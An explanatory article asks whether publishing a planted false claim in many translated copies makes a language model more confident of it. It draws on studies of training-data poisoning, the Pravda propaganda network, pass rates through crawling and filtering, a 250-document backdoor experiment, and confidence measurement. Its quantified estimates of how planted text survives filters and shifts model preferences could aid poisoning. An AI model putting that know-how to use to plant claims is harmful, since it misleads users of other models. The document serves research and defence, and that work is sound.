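# Does repeating a planted claim in many languages make a language model more confident of it?

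## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of what they can state about the world from text that people have written, much of it on the web. Anyone can publish there, and machine translation lets one person publish the same text in dozens of languages at almost no cost. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, already runs its stories in dozens of languages. Experiments can partly answer whether such copies make a model more confident of a false claim than a single version would.

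In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) made up 2,048 facts about things that do not exist, including "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles." Suppose someone puts that sentence on an English web page, and a developer trains a multilingual model on text that includes the page. Now suppose the same person also runs the page through a translator and publishes it in thirty-nine more languages. The sentence is a planted claim, meaning a false or unsupported statement that someone publishes so that language models will learn it or look it up. The other thirty-nine pages are translated copies of it.

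A user then asks, in English, what Cultramive sells. In the first case the model was trained on one page that gives the answer, and in the second on forty, still with only one in English. The other thirty-nine might strengthen the English answer as much as thirty-nine more English pages would. Or they might not affect it, and the model would have learned the claim weakly and separately in each of the forty languages.

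### How one model learns many languages

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If "Cultramive sells" often precedes "silver-plated bicycles" in the text, the adjustments make the second phrase more probable after the first. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose general pretraining covered 17.5 trillion tokens. Developers can later resume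 the same process on newer text, which is called continued pretraining.

An exposure is one occurrence of a claim in a model's training text. Publishing a page does not guarantee an exposure, because developers collect only part of the web and discard much of what they collect. Yandex traced web pages useful for answering its factual test questions and found that 41% had never entered its raw collection and that its filters had removed another 24%.

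Multilingual models are trained on all their languages together and store what they learn in the same weights. The mix of languages is very uneven. For example, the training data in *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for the software that cuts text into tokens, is 36.9% English web text and 33.4% text in 30 other languages. Among those 30, Russian has 266 times the share of Tamil. Outsiders do not know the mix for most commercial models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) lists a model family trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, in undisclosed proportions. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the proportions by letting models generate random text and counting how often each language appears.

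A model that uses the same weights for every language does not automatically share facts between them. The model receives each token as an arbitrary number. The English word "bicycle" and its Arabic equivalent have different numbers, and nothing in the input marks them as names for the same thing, so the model has to learn any link between them during training.

### Two routes into an answer

Text can also reach a model after training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, then give the model a few of the documents they find along with the question. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Yandex relies on retrieval for rare facts and recent information, and on training for the rest.

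*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the retrieval route as a sum over documents *d*:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, *d*) × P(search returns *d* | question)

When a model answers from search results, each document's contribution to an answer's probability is the chance that the search returns the document, multiplied by the chance that the model gives that answer after reading it. Translated copies that the search never returns therefore add nothing, however many there are, while a single page that always comes first can determine the answer by itself. Copies matter only if they change what the search returns, or if reading the same answer in several documents makes the model more likely to give it.

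A single web page can be enough to get a chatbot to repeat a false claim. In an interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes posting an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with a rival article and failed. Germain guesses that this was because more pages repeated the first claim by then, including a BBC article that said it was untrue. This is a guess about one case, but it suggests that the number of pages can matter when two claims compete.

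Retrieval can bring a planted claim into a model's answers quickly, and should no longer do so once the pages are gone. Training takes longer (Yandex needed about six months to develop its model), and deleting a page after training does not remove its effect from the weights.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether forty copies make a model more confident bundles together three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

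*Does a claim cross between languages?* A model that has read about Cultramive only in Arabic may not be able to answer questions about it in English. For an English question, an English page is a native exposure and an Arabic page is a foreign one. In ordinary two-language models that Gaber and colleagues trained from scratch, a foreign exposure was worth about 1% to 6% of a native one.

*Do exposures in several languages add up?* They might not, even if claims cross between languages. One German copy might carry the claim into English, and the Dutch and Danish copies might then add nothing. Learning has diminishing returns within a single language too. Gaber and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. If the curve were exactly logarithmic, going from 20 exposures to 100 would help as much as going from 100 to 500. But variety seems to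 help. In short runs of continued pretraining, Yandex compared repeating encyclopedia pages word for word with mixing in reworded versions, and the mixture scored 4.6 percentage points higher on questions about the pages. A translation is also a kind of rewording, but Yandex's experiment did not test whether translations bring the same benefit.

*Does the sum raise confidence, or only recall?* Gaber and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions and counted correct answers. A model that gives bicycles slightly more probability than any other option gets the same score as one that gives bicycles nearly all the probability. More copies could therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one while the model's confidence in it stays low, or greatly raise its confidence in an answer it already gave without changing the score.

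### What "confident" can mean

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways, and the results often disagree.

The most direct is to read the probabilities. Model preference compares two competing answers to the same question:

model preference = log p(claim | question) − log p(rival answer | question)

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) uses this difference with the sign reversed, so that a positive number favours the true answer. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the answer's log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Suppose the question is what Cultramive sells, and the model gives the claim, "silver-plated bicycles", a probability of 0.02 and its rival, "garden furniture", 0.005. The claim is four times as likely, so the preference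 is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. If further training moves the two probabilities to 0.08 and 0.004, the ratio is 20 and the preference about 3.0. The model now favours the claim much more strongly over its rival, but would still produce exactly those words only 8% of the time.

A model's measured preference for a claim depends heavily on which rival answer the claim is compared with. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) illustrates this with a model that copies the frequencies in its training text. If half of the answers in the text are correct and the other half are spread evenly over N different errors, the correct answer has probability 0.5 and each error has probability 0.5/N. The correct answer is then N times as probable as any single error, even though the text is evenly split between correct and incorrect answers. A planted claim could gain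 the same advantage, because all its copies give one answer while the alternatives are spread over many. Preference is therefore most informative when measured as a change, using the same question and the same rival before and after the extra copies are added.

Used this way, the measure detects changes that right-or-wrong scoring misses. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained small models on false statements about capital cities and compared them with models trained on true ones. In one of the small models, some facts survived, meaning that the true capital still scored higher than the false one, so a test of recall would have shown no change in them. But for those facts, the average preference for the false capital had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 per token. The scores are divided by the number of tokens so that long names are not penalized. Per token, the true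 name went from being about a hundred million times as likely as the false one to 1.16 times as likely.

The second way is to ask the same question repeatedly and check how often the answer is the same. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) drew ten answers per question and took the share of the most common one, so seven "bicycles" out of ten would count as 0.7. This works even when a company does not share the token probabilities.

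Stated confidence, the third, is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". It is the only one of the three that an ordinary user is likely to see. It also tends to be high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence that the token probabilities implied.

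None of these numbers shows by itself whether the confidence is deserved. That is a matter of calibration, the match between confidence and how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual error measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

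A calibration error of zero is perfect. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model how likely it was to resolve each of a set of open mathematical problems, then had it try 87 of them. Its average estimate was 61.7% and its success rate was 10.3%, with a calibration error of 0.513. Still, when a problem it resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A model's confidence can therefore be far too high overall and still carry some information about which answers to trust.

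The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated. There is also no settled ranking of the confidence measures. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions and stated percentages the worst, but when models answered freely, verbal hedges did somewhat better than token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure does best can change with how the comparison is set up, even for identical answers.

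A more basic problem with using stated confidence to measure the effect of extra copies is that it may already be near its maximum. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies gave 120 of their 167 wrong answers a confidence rating of about 80 or higher out of 100. If a model's stated confidence is already 95 after one exposure, thirty-nine more can hardly raise it. Model preference has no such ceiling, so it is the better measure here, but it requires access to the token probabilities. Companies often withhold these for their strongest models, so much of the evidence comes from smaller, open ones.

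### New claims and contradicting claims

A planted claim about what Cultramive sells is easy to instill because no earlier text about the company contradicts it. Topics with little reliable text are known as data voids, and a few pages can dominate them. A claim that Marseille is the capital of France is harder to instill because the model has seen Paris named as the capital many times. Its preference for Marseille therefore starts out strongly negative, and every exposure to the false claim works against that earlier training.

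Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested claims across the range between these extremes. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 generated documents per false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and sorted the claims by plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The others, in decreasing order of plausibility, were false but conceivable news from earlier years, technical falsehoods that sound right (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane), and absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model mostly used the plausible claims in related tasks and defended them in argument. The absurd ones were brittle. The model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it in physics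 problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

Many real planted claims fall in between, attaching a new falsehood to events covered in the model's training data. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts saying that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. It sometimes did so without the inflated number, so even recall of a planted claim can be partial.

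The distinction matters for the title question because the best evidence on repetition across languages and the best evidence on confidence come from opposite ends of this range. Gaber and colleagues carefully varied the language of the exposures, but they used only new facts and measured only accuracy. Churina and colleagues tracked preference as false statements accumulated, but those statements contradicted well-known facts and were not spread over several languages in training. Neither experiment measured how a model's preference changes as the number of translated copies of one claim grows.

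## Translated copies on the web and how many reach training data

Publishers were putting the same text on the web in many languages well before ChatGPT, and the widest count of these copies uses pages from those years. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) draws on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. An earlier project had converted the archive's sentences into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and had paired the closest matches between languages. Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups, so if "hello" matches both "hola" and "olá", all three go into one group.

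The final dataset contained 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages, sorted into 2.19 billion groups of translations. Of the sentences, 57.1% were multi-way parallel, meaning that their group spanned three or more languages. This kind of text was more common in languages with less data. The average group size was 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data and 4.0 for the ten with the most.

The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that have at least one translation, not of the whole web. In the same crawls, 9.4% of all distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French ones had a match in another language.

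None of these sentences is labeled as machine translation, so Thompson and colleagues inferred it from quality. They scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions with a program that estimates translation quality. Pairs from two-language groups averaged 74.5 and pairs from groups of eight or more languages averaged 68.3, with a drop in every direction. A human translation should not get worse because the same page has also been translated into other languages, but the average would fall if the most widely translated pages were the ones that had gone through cheap translation software.

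The inference is reasonable but indirect, because widely translated text also differs in content. It is shorter and more predictable, and it contains more chat and opinion (40.1% of English sentences in the groups with the most languages, against 22.5% in two-language groups). When Thompson and colleagues searched the web for a sample of these sentences, most came from low-effort articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Someone had apparently written the articles in English and translated them in bulk to earn advertising money. The difference in quality remained when the researchers compared sentences of the same length.

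The crawls ran from December 2017 to February 2020, and newer estimates are narrower in scope. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a training dataset in 101 languages from about 2021. At least 29.8% of the roughly 144,000 documents had web addresses that marked them as one of many automatic language versions of the same site, which makes them translated copies in the strict sense. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, and only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. All the documents had already passed the dataset's filters.

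*DocHPLT* (2025) matches whole web documents with English counterparts, including 8.5 million in Finnish, 6.0 million in Bulgarian and 4.4 million in Arabic. The matches are often partial. The Finnish documents average 62 sentences, with about 16 matched passages per pair. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another large web collection, speakers of 23 languages read random samples and marked the text that seemed unnatural. The share they marked varied widely by language, but the label covered spam and boilerplate as well as "very obvious machine translation", so there is no separate rate for translation. None of these sources gives a current figure for the whole web.

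### The Pravda network

Most of that repetition is unrelated to propaganda. The main documented case of one operation publishing political text in many languages is the Pravda network, which has no connection to the Russian newspapers of that name. *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, was the first public account of the network. VIGINUM identified 193 sites on shared infrastructure. Of these, 147 covered Russian and Ukrainian localities, 41 aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, and five, launched in June 2023, aimed at readers in western countries that support Ukraine.

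The sites published only copies of posts from pro-Russian social media accounts (mostly on the messaging service Telegram), stories from Russian news agencies, and announcements from official websites. The western sites apparently ran agency stories through translation software. The French version of one story from the agency TASS translated the surname of Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, as the word for "column".

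In *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst traced the Pravda network's earliest articles to March 2014. Like VIGINUM, they linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, with editions in languages as small as Welsh, Basque and Galician. Some of the expansion involved no translation, since the sites for Moldova and the Baltic states, for example, published in Russian.

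By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 sites in 47 languages, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). The sites were still adding around 18,000 articles a day, more than a year after the European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

An older figure looks too high compared with this count. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone, and Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) repeat that number in *TildeOpen LLM*. CheckFirst counted 6.8 million articles for 2025 and 5.2 million for 2026, which leaves only about 3 million of its total for the year and a half before 2025. CheckFirst removed possible duplicates, which may account for some of the gap.

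These totals don't show how many languages a typical claim appeared in. The English hub has 2.4 million articles and the Spanish, French, German and US editions have between 0.8 and 1.1 million each, so five of the 88 sites hold around 40% of the total. VIGINUM also found that the operators chose different sources for different audiences. The French site, for instance, drew heavily on French-language Telegram channels. Two editions can therefore share some stories and differ in many others, and 47 is an upper limit on how many languages any one claim appeared in, not an average.

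### What the network is for

Researchers have documented the Pravda network's copying, translation and volume in detail, but they have had to infer its aim, and their accounts of it have shifted. To VIGINUM, the main aim seemed to be to present Russia's invasion favourably and discredit Ukraine to as wide an audience as possible. A year later, DFRLab and CheckFirst said the network served to reach more readers and get around sanctions on Russian media. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) again described it as a channel for outlets that could no longer reach audiences abroad. Within a week, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) called the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain language models.

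These purposes are compatible, but there is some support for the last one, because few people read the sites and a publisher who wanted human readers might have changed its approach. The five western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, and in November of that year they averaged about 31,000 visits each. If they were still publishing at the same rate, that was roughly three visits per new article.

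But automated copying is cheap enough to continue with hardly any readers, and the operators were already running news aggregators a decade ago, long before anyone could have been targeting chatbots. VIGINUM also found signs of search engine optimisation, with the French site at the top of Google's results for some narrow queries. That would attract human readers as well as chatbots that search the web. Audits have found chatbots repeating the network's claims, but Nelly P. notes that some researchers attribute this to data voids rather than deliberate manipulation.

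A developer's training-data filters treat a translated page the same way whether its publisher wanted readers, advertising money or influence over a model.

### From published page to training text

A web page reaches a model's training data only after a crawler fetches it, other software extracts its text, and a series of filters lets it through. In Yandex's tracing of useful web pages, described earlier, more pages were lost at the crawling step than at the filters.

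Crawling has also missed most of the Pravda network. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later count is probably only a few percent of what the English site had published by then, and each monthly crawl holds around 2 billion pages. DFRLab counted only English articles, so the number of translated copies in Common Crawl is unknown.

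Planted claims may also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, mostly Russian and Ukrainian. The sentences these links support may carry the network's claims into training data, though the links alone do not.

A page in Common Crawl does not automatically end up in a model. DFRLab tested this by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published, so DFRLab used older material. One article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, appeared in Common Crawl at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost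 word for word. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any content from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived.

DFRLab concludes that archiving text is not enough to get it into a model. That is surely right, but the test is weak evidence that Meta left out the Doppelgänger pages, because models seldom reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training data. When Bergmanis and colleagues prompted their own model, TildeOpen, with the first halves of 965 documents from its training data, it rarely reproduced the second halves. An Estonian medical text was a partial exception. It appeared five times in Estonian in the training data, counting two copies in a set of translated sentence pairs, and the data also included versions in other languages. The Estonian repeats alone could explain the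 result, but the case shows that translated copies of one document did reach the same model.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the stages after crawling. They studied planted comments under other people's web pages, and simulated the process on saved pages instead of posting anything on live sites. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

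P(in training data) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes filters)

≈ 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl release from December 2025, then replaced existing comments with short planted questions and answers. A standard extraction tool, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of these insertions.

The last step used filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept the 40.4% of those that it recognised as English. A quality filter, which scores how much a page resembles good training text, kept 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages.

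A 0.13% chance is not negligible, given that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters did little to single out planted text, because they assess whether a page reads like ordinary prose, and a false claim can be written that way. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted comments.

Adding a filter that removes duplicate documents did not change how many of the planted comments survived. This was expected, since each comment was on a different page, and it tells us little about how forty versions of a whole article would fare. Graf and colleagues also tested rephrasing, because some developers have a model rephrase web pages before training on them. Planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rephrased documents, while strings of random characters almost never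 did.

The 0.13% figure does not apply to a network like Pravda. Pravda publishes on its own sites and does not need to post in comment sections, so the first factor is irrelevant. But Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, which leaves out the crawling step, where most Pravda articles seem to be lost.

The figure also does not apply to other languages. A large part of the losses comes from the language filter, which only enforces a decision to train on English. A Finnish copy would almost certainly fail it. A developer of a multilingual model would put the same page in the Finnish collection and apply different rules and a different quality filter. Graf and colleagues did not measure the pass rate under those conditions.

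A more general version of their product applies to translated copies:

expected exposures = Σ P(crawled) × P(extracted | crawled) × P(kept | extracted)

The expected number of exposures is the sum of every copy's chance of reaching the training data, which depends on its site and language. Suppose that each of the forty pages about Cultramive, the invented bicycle company, has a 1% chance. The expected number of exposures is then 0.4. If the pages' chances are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one exposure, so the most likely outcome is none.

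Translated copies don't reach training data independently of one another, because copies from one publisher tend to share a web domain. Bergmanis and colleagues, who work at the Latvian company Tilde, removed the Pravda network's domains from the data for TildeOpen, a model that supports 34 European languages. A blocklist of addresses works in any language, so it can remove every translation on a listed site, but it misses copies reposted on other sites. Bergmanis and colleagues still found propaganda in the Russian data after this step, so they sorted the documents by topic and removed whole groups on subjects such as geopolitics and war, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda in this way.

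Common Crawl revisits sites, so it can also collect the same page more than once. It collected one RT article 17 times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets, after filtering. Of these, 58 million were distinct.

Their count is also some of the best evidence on what reaches training data in languages other than English. State media supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. The category includes independent public broadcasters, and only 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages came from outlets under government control. Still, a handful of publishers can supply a noticeable part of a model's training text in a small language, where a translated copy competes with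 less other text. In Russian, which has far more text of other kinds, state media's share was 1.0%.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found Chinese state-coordinated media in open training datasets. They also found that continued pretraining on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

### What planted text did to trained models

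Graf and colleagues also tested how planted comments affect models trained on them. They trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on English web text, mixing in questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

They then took 20 new questions and answers for each pair of rivals and made a second version of each with the names swapped. The score is how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that favoured the planted side, so it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. Models without planted text scored between 52% and 55%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

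| Model size (weights) | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest model, increasing the planted text tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, added only 0.3 points to the score. The score does not measure how strong the model's preferences are, so they may have kept getting stronger, but the extra repetition hardly changed which side the model favoured.

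At the lowest rate, larger models look more susceptible, partly because Graf and colleagues gave them more training text. At the same percentage, the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. Even 0.001% came to around 520,000 tokens for the largest model. If each question and answer took about 50 tokens, that is about 10,000 exposures, far more than forty translated pages could supply.

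The last column shows the effect after instruction tuning, which is further training on example replies that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The examples contained no planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower rates, the effect before tuning was smaller, and the largest model kept about a fifth of it. When Graf and colleagues planted the same kind of text without labels marking question and answer, the largest model showed no measurable effect after tuning.

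This seems to conflict with DFRLab's warning that planted text can cause the "permanent compromise" of a model. DFRLab cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to affect models with up to 13 billion weights. But that experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase, and nothing in ordinary text would train a model to drop that reaction. A preference for Boeing can be weakened by all the other text about Boeing and Airbus in the training data. No such text counters the claim about Cultramive, so it might survive tuning better than a brand preference does. Graf and colleagues did not test claims of that kind.

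## What repetition in one language does to a model's confidence

The natural way to judge the effect of thirty-nine translations of the first page about Cultramive is to compare it with the effect of thirty-nine more English pages. If the extra English pages hardly raised a model's confidence in its English answer, there would be little reason to expect translations to raise it more.

### From one exposure to many

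Each time the model trains on the sentence about Cultramive, its weights change slightly. The size of the change depends on a penalty called the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

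The worse the prediction, the larger the correction. Just before it produces probabilities, the model has a score for every token, and the pressure to raise the right token's score is proportional to the shortfall:

push on the right token's score ∝ 1 − p

If the model gives "bicycles" a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98 on this scale. At a probability of 0.9 the push is 0.1, so another copy of a claim the model already predicts well changes the model very little.

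The formula explains why gains shrink near certainty, but not why they shrink while p is small, when 1 − p hardly changes. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that gains do shrink this early, and that forgetting also limits what repetition can achieve. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, while inserting passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted some passages once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each insertion, the log probability of the passage's key phrases jumped, then sank again as the model trained on other text. The first exposure had the largest effect.

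A simple calculation shows how forgetting flattens the curve. Suppose each exposure adds an amount g to a claim's log probability, and a fraction r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After n exposures the total is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.8, the total is 3.4g after five exposures, 4.5g after ten and 5.0g after forty, so the last thirty exposures add about half as much as the first one did. These numbers are only an illustration. In Chang and colleagues' models, forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then slower, so the real total would not level off so completely.

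The spacing of the copies matters too. In this experiment, the insertions were roughly 0.4 billion tokens apart. If forty pages were spread evenly over the 17.5 trillion tokens of Yandex's general pretraining, the gap would be about 440 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as long. Much of the gain from one page could disappear before the model saw the next. Chang and colleagues suggest that this forgetting is why models are poor at facts that seldom appear in their training text.

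The model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. Larger training batches, meaning more text per adjustment of the weights, slowed forgetting. Models with more prior training did not learn faster.

### Varied wording and the case of translation

Chang and colleagues found that training a model on ten identical passages raised the log probability of a test sentence more than training it on ten paraphrases, even when the test sentence was itself a paraphrase. But the gain from identical passages faded faster, and by the end of the run the log probabilities were similar.

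An earlier experiment found a far larger benefit from variety. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and trained small models on their biographies, repeating each one hundreds of times. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With a single biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

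The difference came from where the models stored the facts. A model trained on only one version of a person's biography can predict the employer from everything that comes before it, including the birth date and the university. It learns something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 works in Menlo Park", which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by trying to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the text. They could identify the employer only immediately before the text named it when the model had trained on one fixed biography, but almost every time near the start, before any facts had appeared, when it had trained on varied ones.

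Sentence order mattered as well as wording. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in one fixed sentence order, and 70% with one wording in five different sentence orders.

These results probably exaggerate how badly a real model would learn from identical copies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the practice questions into pretraining instead of saving them for later, accuracy with a single biography was 86.6%. Web text contains many questions and answers, and it describes many people in several ways. In the experiment, varied biographies of some people helped the models answer questions about others who had only one.

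Allen-Zhu and Li also tried translation as a way to vary the wording, but mention the result only in a footnote. Translating the biographies from English into French raised accuracy to about 40%, close to the 41% for five English wordings in a fixed order. The similarity makes some sense, since a translation also replaces the words and keeps the order. But the footnote does not give the number of translations or the amount of other French text, so the match could be a coincidence. The test also measured correct answers, not confidence.

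In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo-2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating each document, mixing in nine paraphrases, and adding "auxiliary views", which present the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter or questions and answers. Every version used the same number of tokens. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-weight model, in the set-up that most closely resembled its original pretraining.

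| Training text | Factual questions answered correctly | Average log probability of the tested phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | −16.30 |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | −11.99 |

Paraphrases added almost nothing here, while auxiliary views clearly helped. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helps mainly when training batches are small. They suggest that this explains why Chang and colleagues saw little benefit from paraphrasing and Allen-Zhu and Li saw a large one.

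A faithful translation changes the words but keeps the content, order and point of view, so it seems closer to a paraphrase than to an auxiliary view. If so, and because developers train large models in large batches, a model would gain little from the variety among forty translations of one article, but might gain a good deal from forty articles that each told the story differently. This is an inference from English text, since Lee and colleagues did not test translations.

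Repeating the originals made the tested phrases about 540 times as probable on average (last column of the table), but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.9 percentage points. The model trained on auxiliary views alone answered more questions correctly but gave the phrases a lower probability, presumably because the phrases came almost word for word from the originals. Some of the confidence that repetition builds is therefore in a particular wording. A Finnish copy cannot strengthen an English phrase in that way, so it can contribute to an English answer only through its meaning.

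The experiment by Gaber and colleagues does not show whether translating a claim has the same effect as rewording it. They translated each made-up fact and then had a model expand it into 200 to 300 short texts in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. The English training texts were therefore already quite varied before texts in other languages were added, and those texts were not translations of the English ones.

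### Repeating a claim that the model has reason to reject

Nothing in the training data contradicts the claim about Cultramive. Churina and colleagues tested what repetition does when the data contains conflicting claims, by continuing the pretraining of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible falsehood, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, or that the capital of France is Marseille instead of Paris. For each pair, they generated statements of both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, academic papers and social media, and varied the share that was false. There were probably several hundred statements about each fact, so even a false share of 10% would have meant dozens of false statements.

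The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The third column gives the 3-billion-weight model's average preference for the false answer over the true one, based on only the first token of each answer. For comparison, the last column gives the preference a model would have if it simply copied the odds in the new training text.

| False share of statements | Replies giving the false answer, all sizes | Average preference for the false answer, 3 billion weights | Log odds in the training text |
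|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | −3 to −4 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | 7.3 | no limit |

The largest model reached the highest rate of false replies, about 64%. As the false share rose, the models mainly switched from the true answer to the false one, while the rate of ambiguous replies, which matched neither answer, mostly stayed between 25% and 35%.

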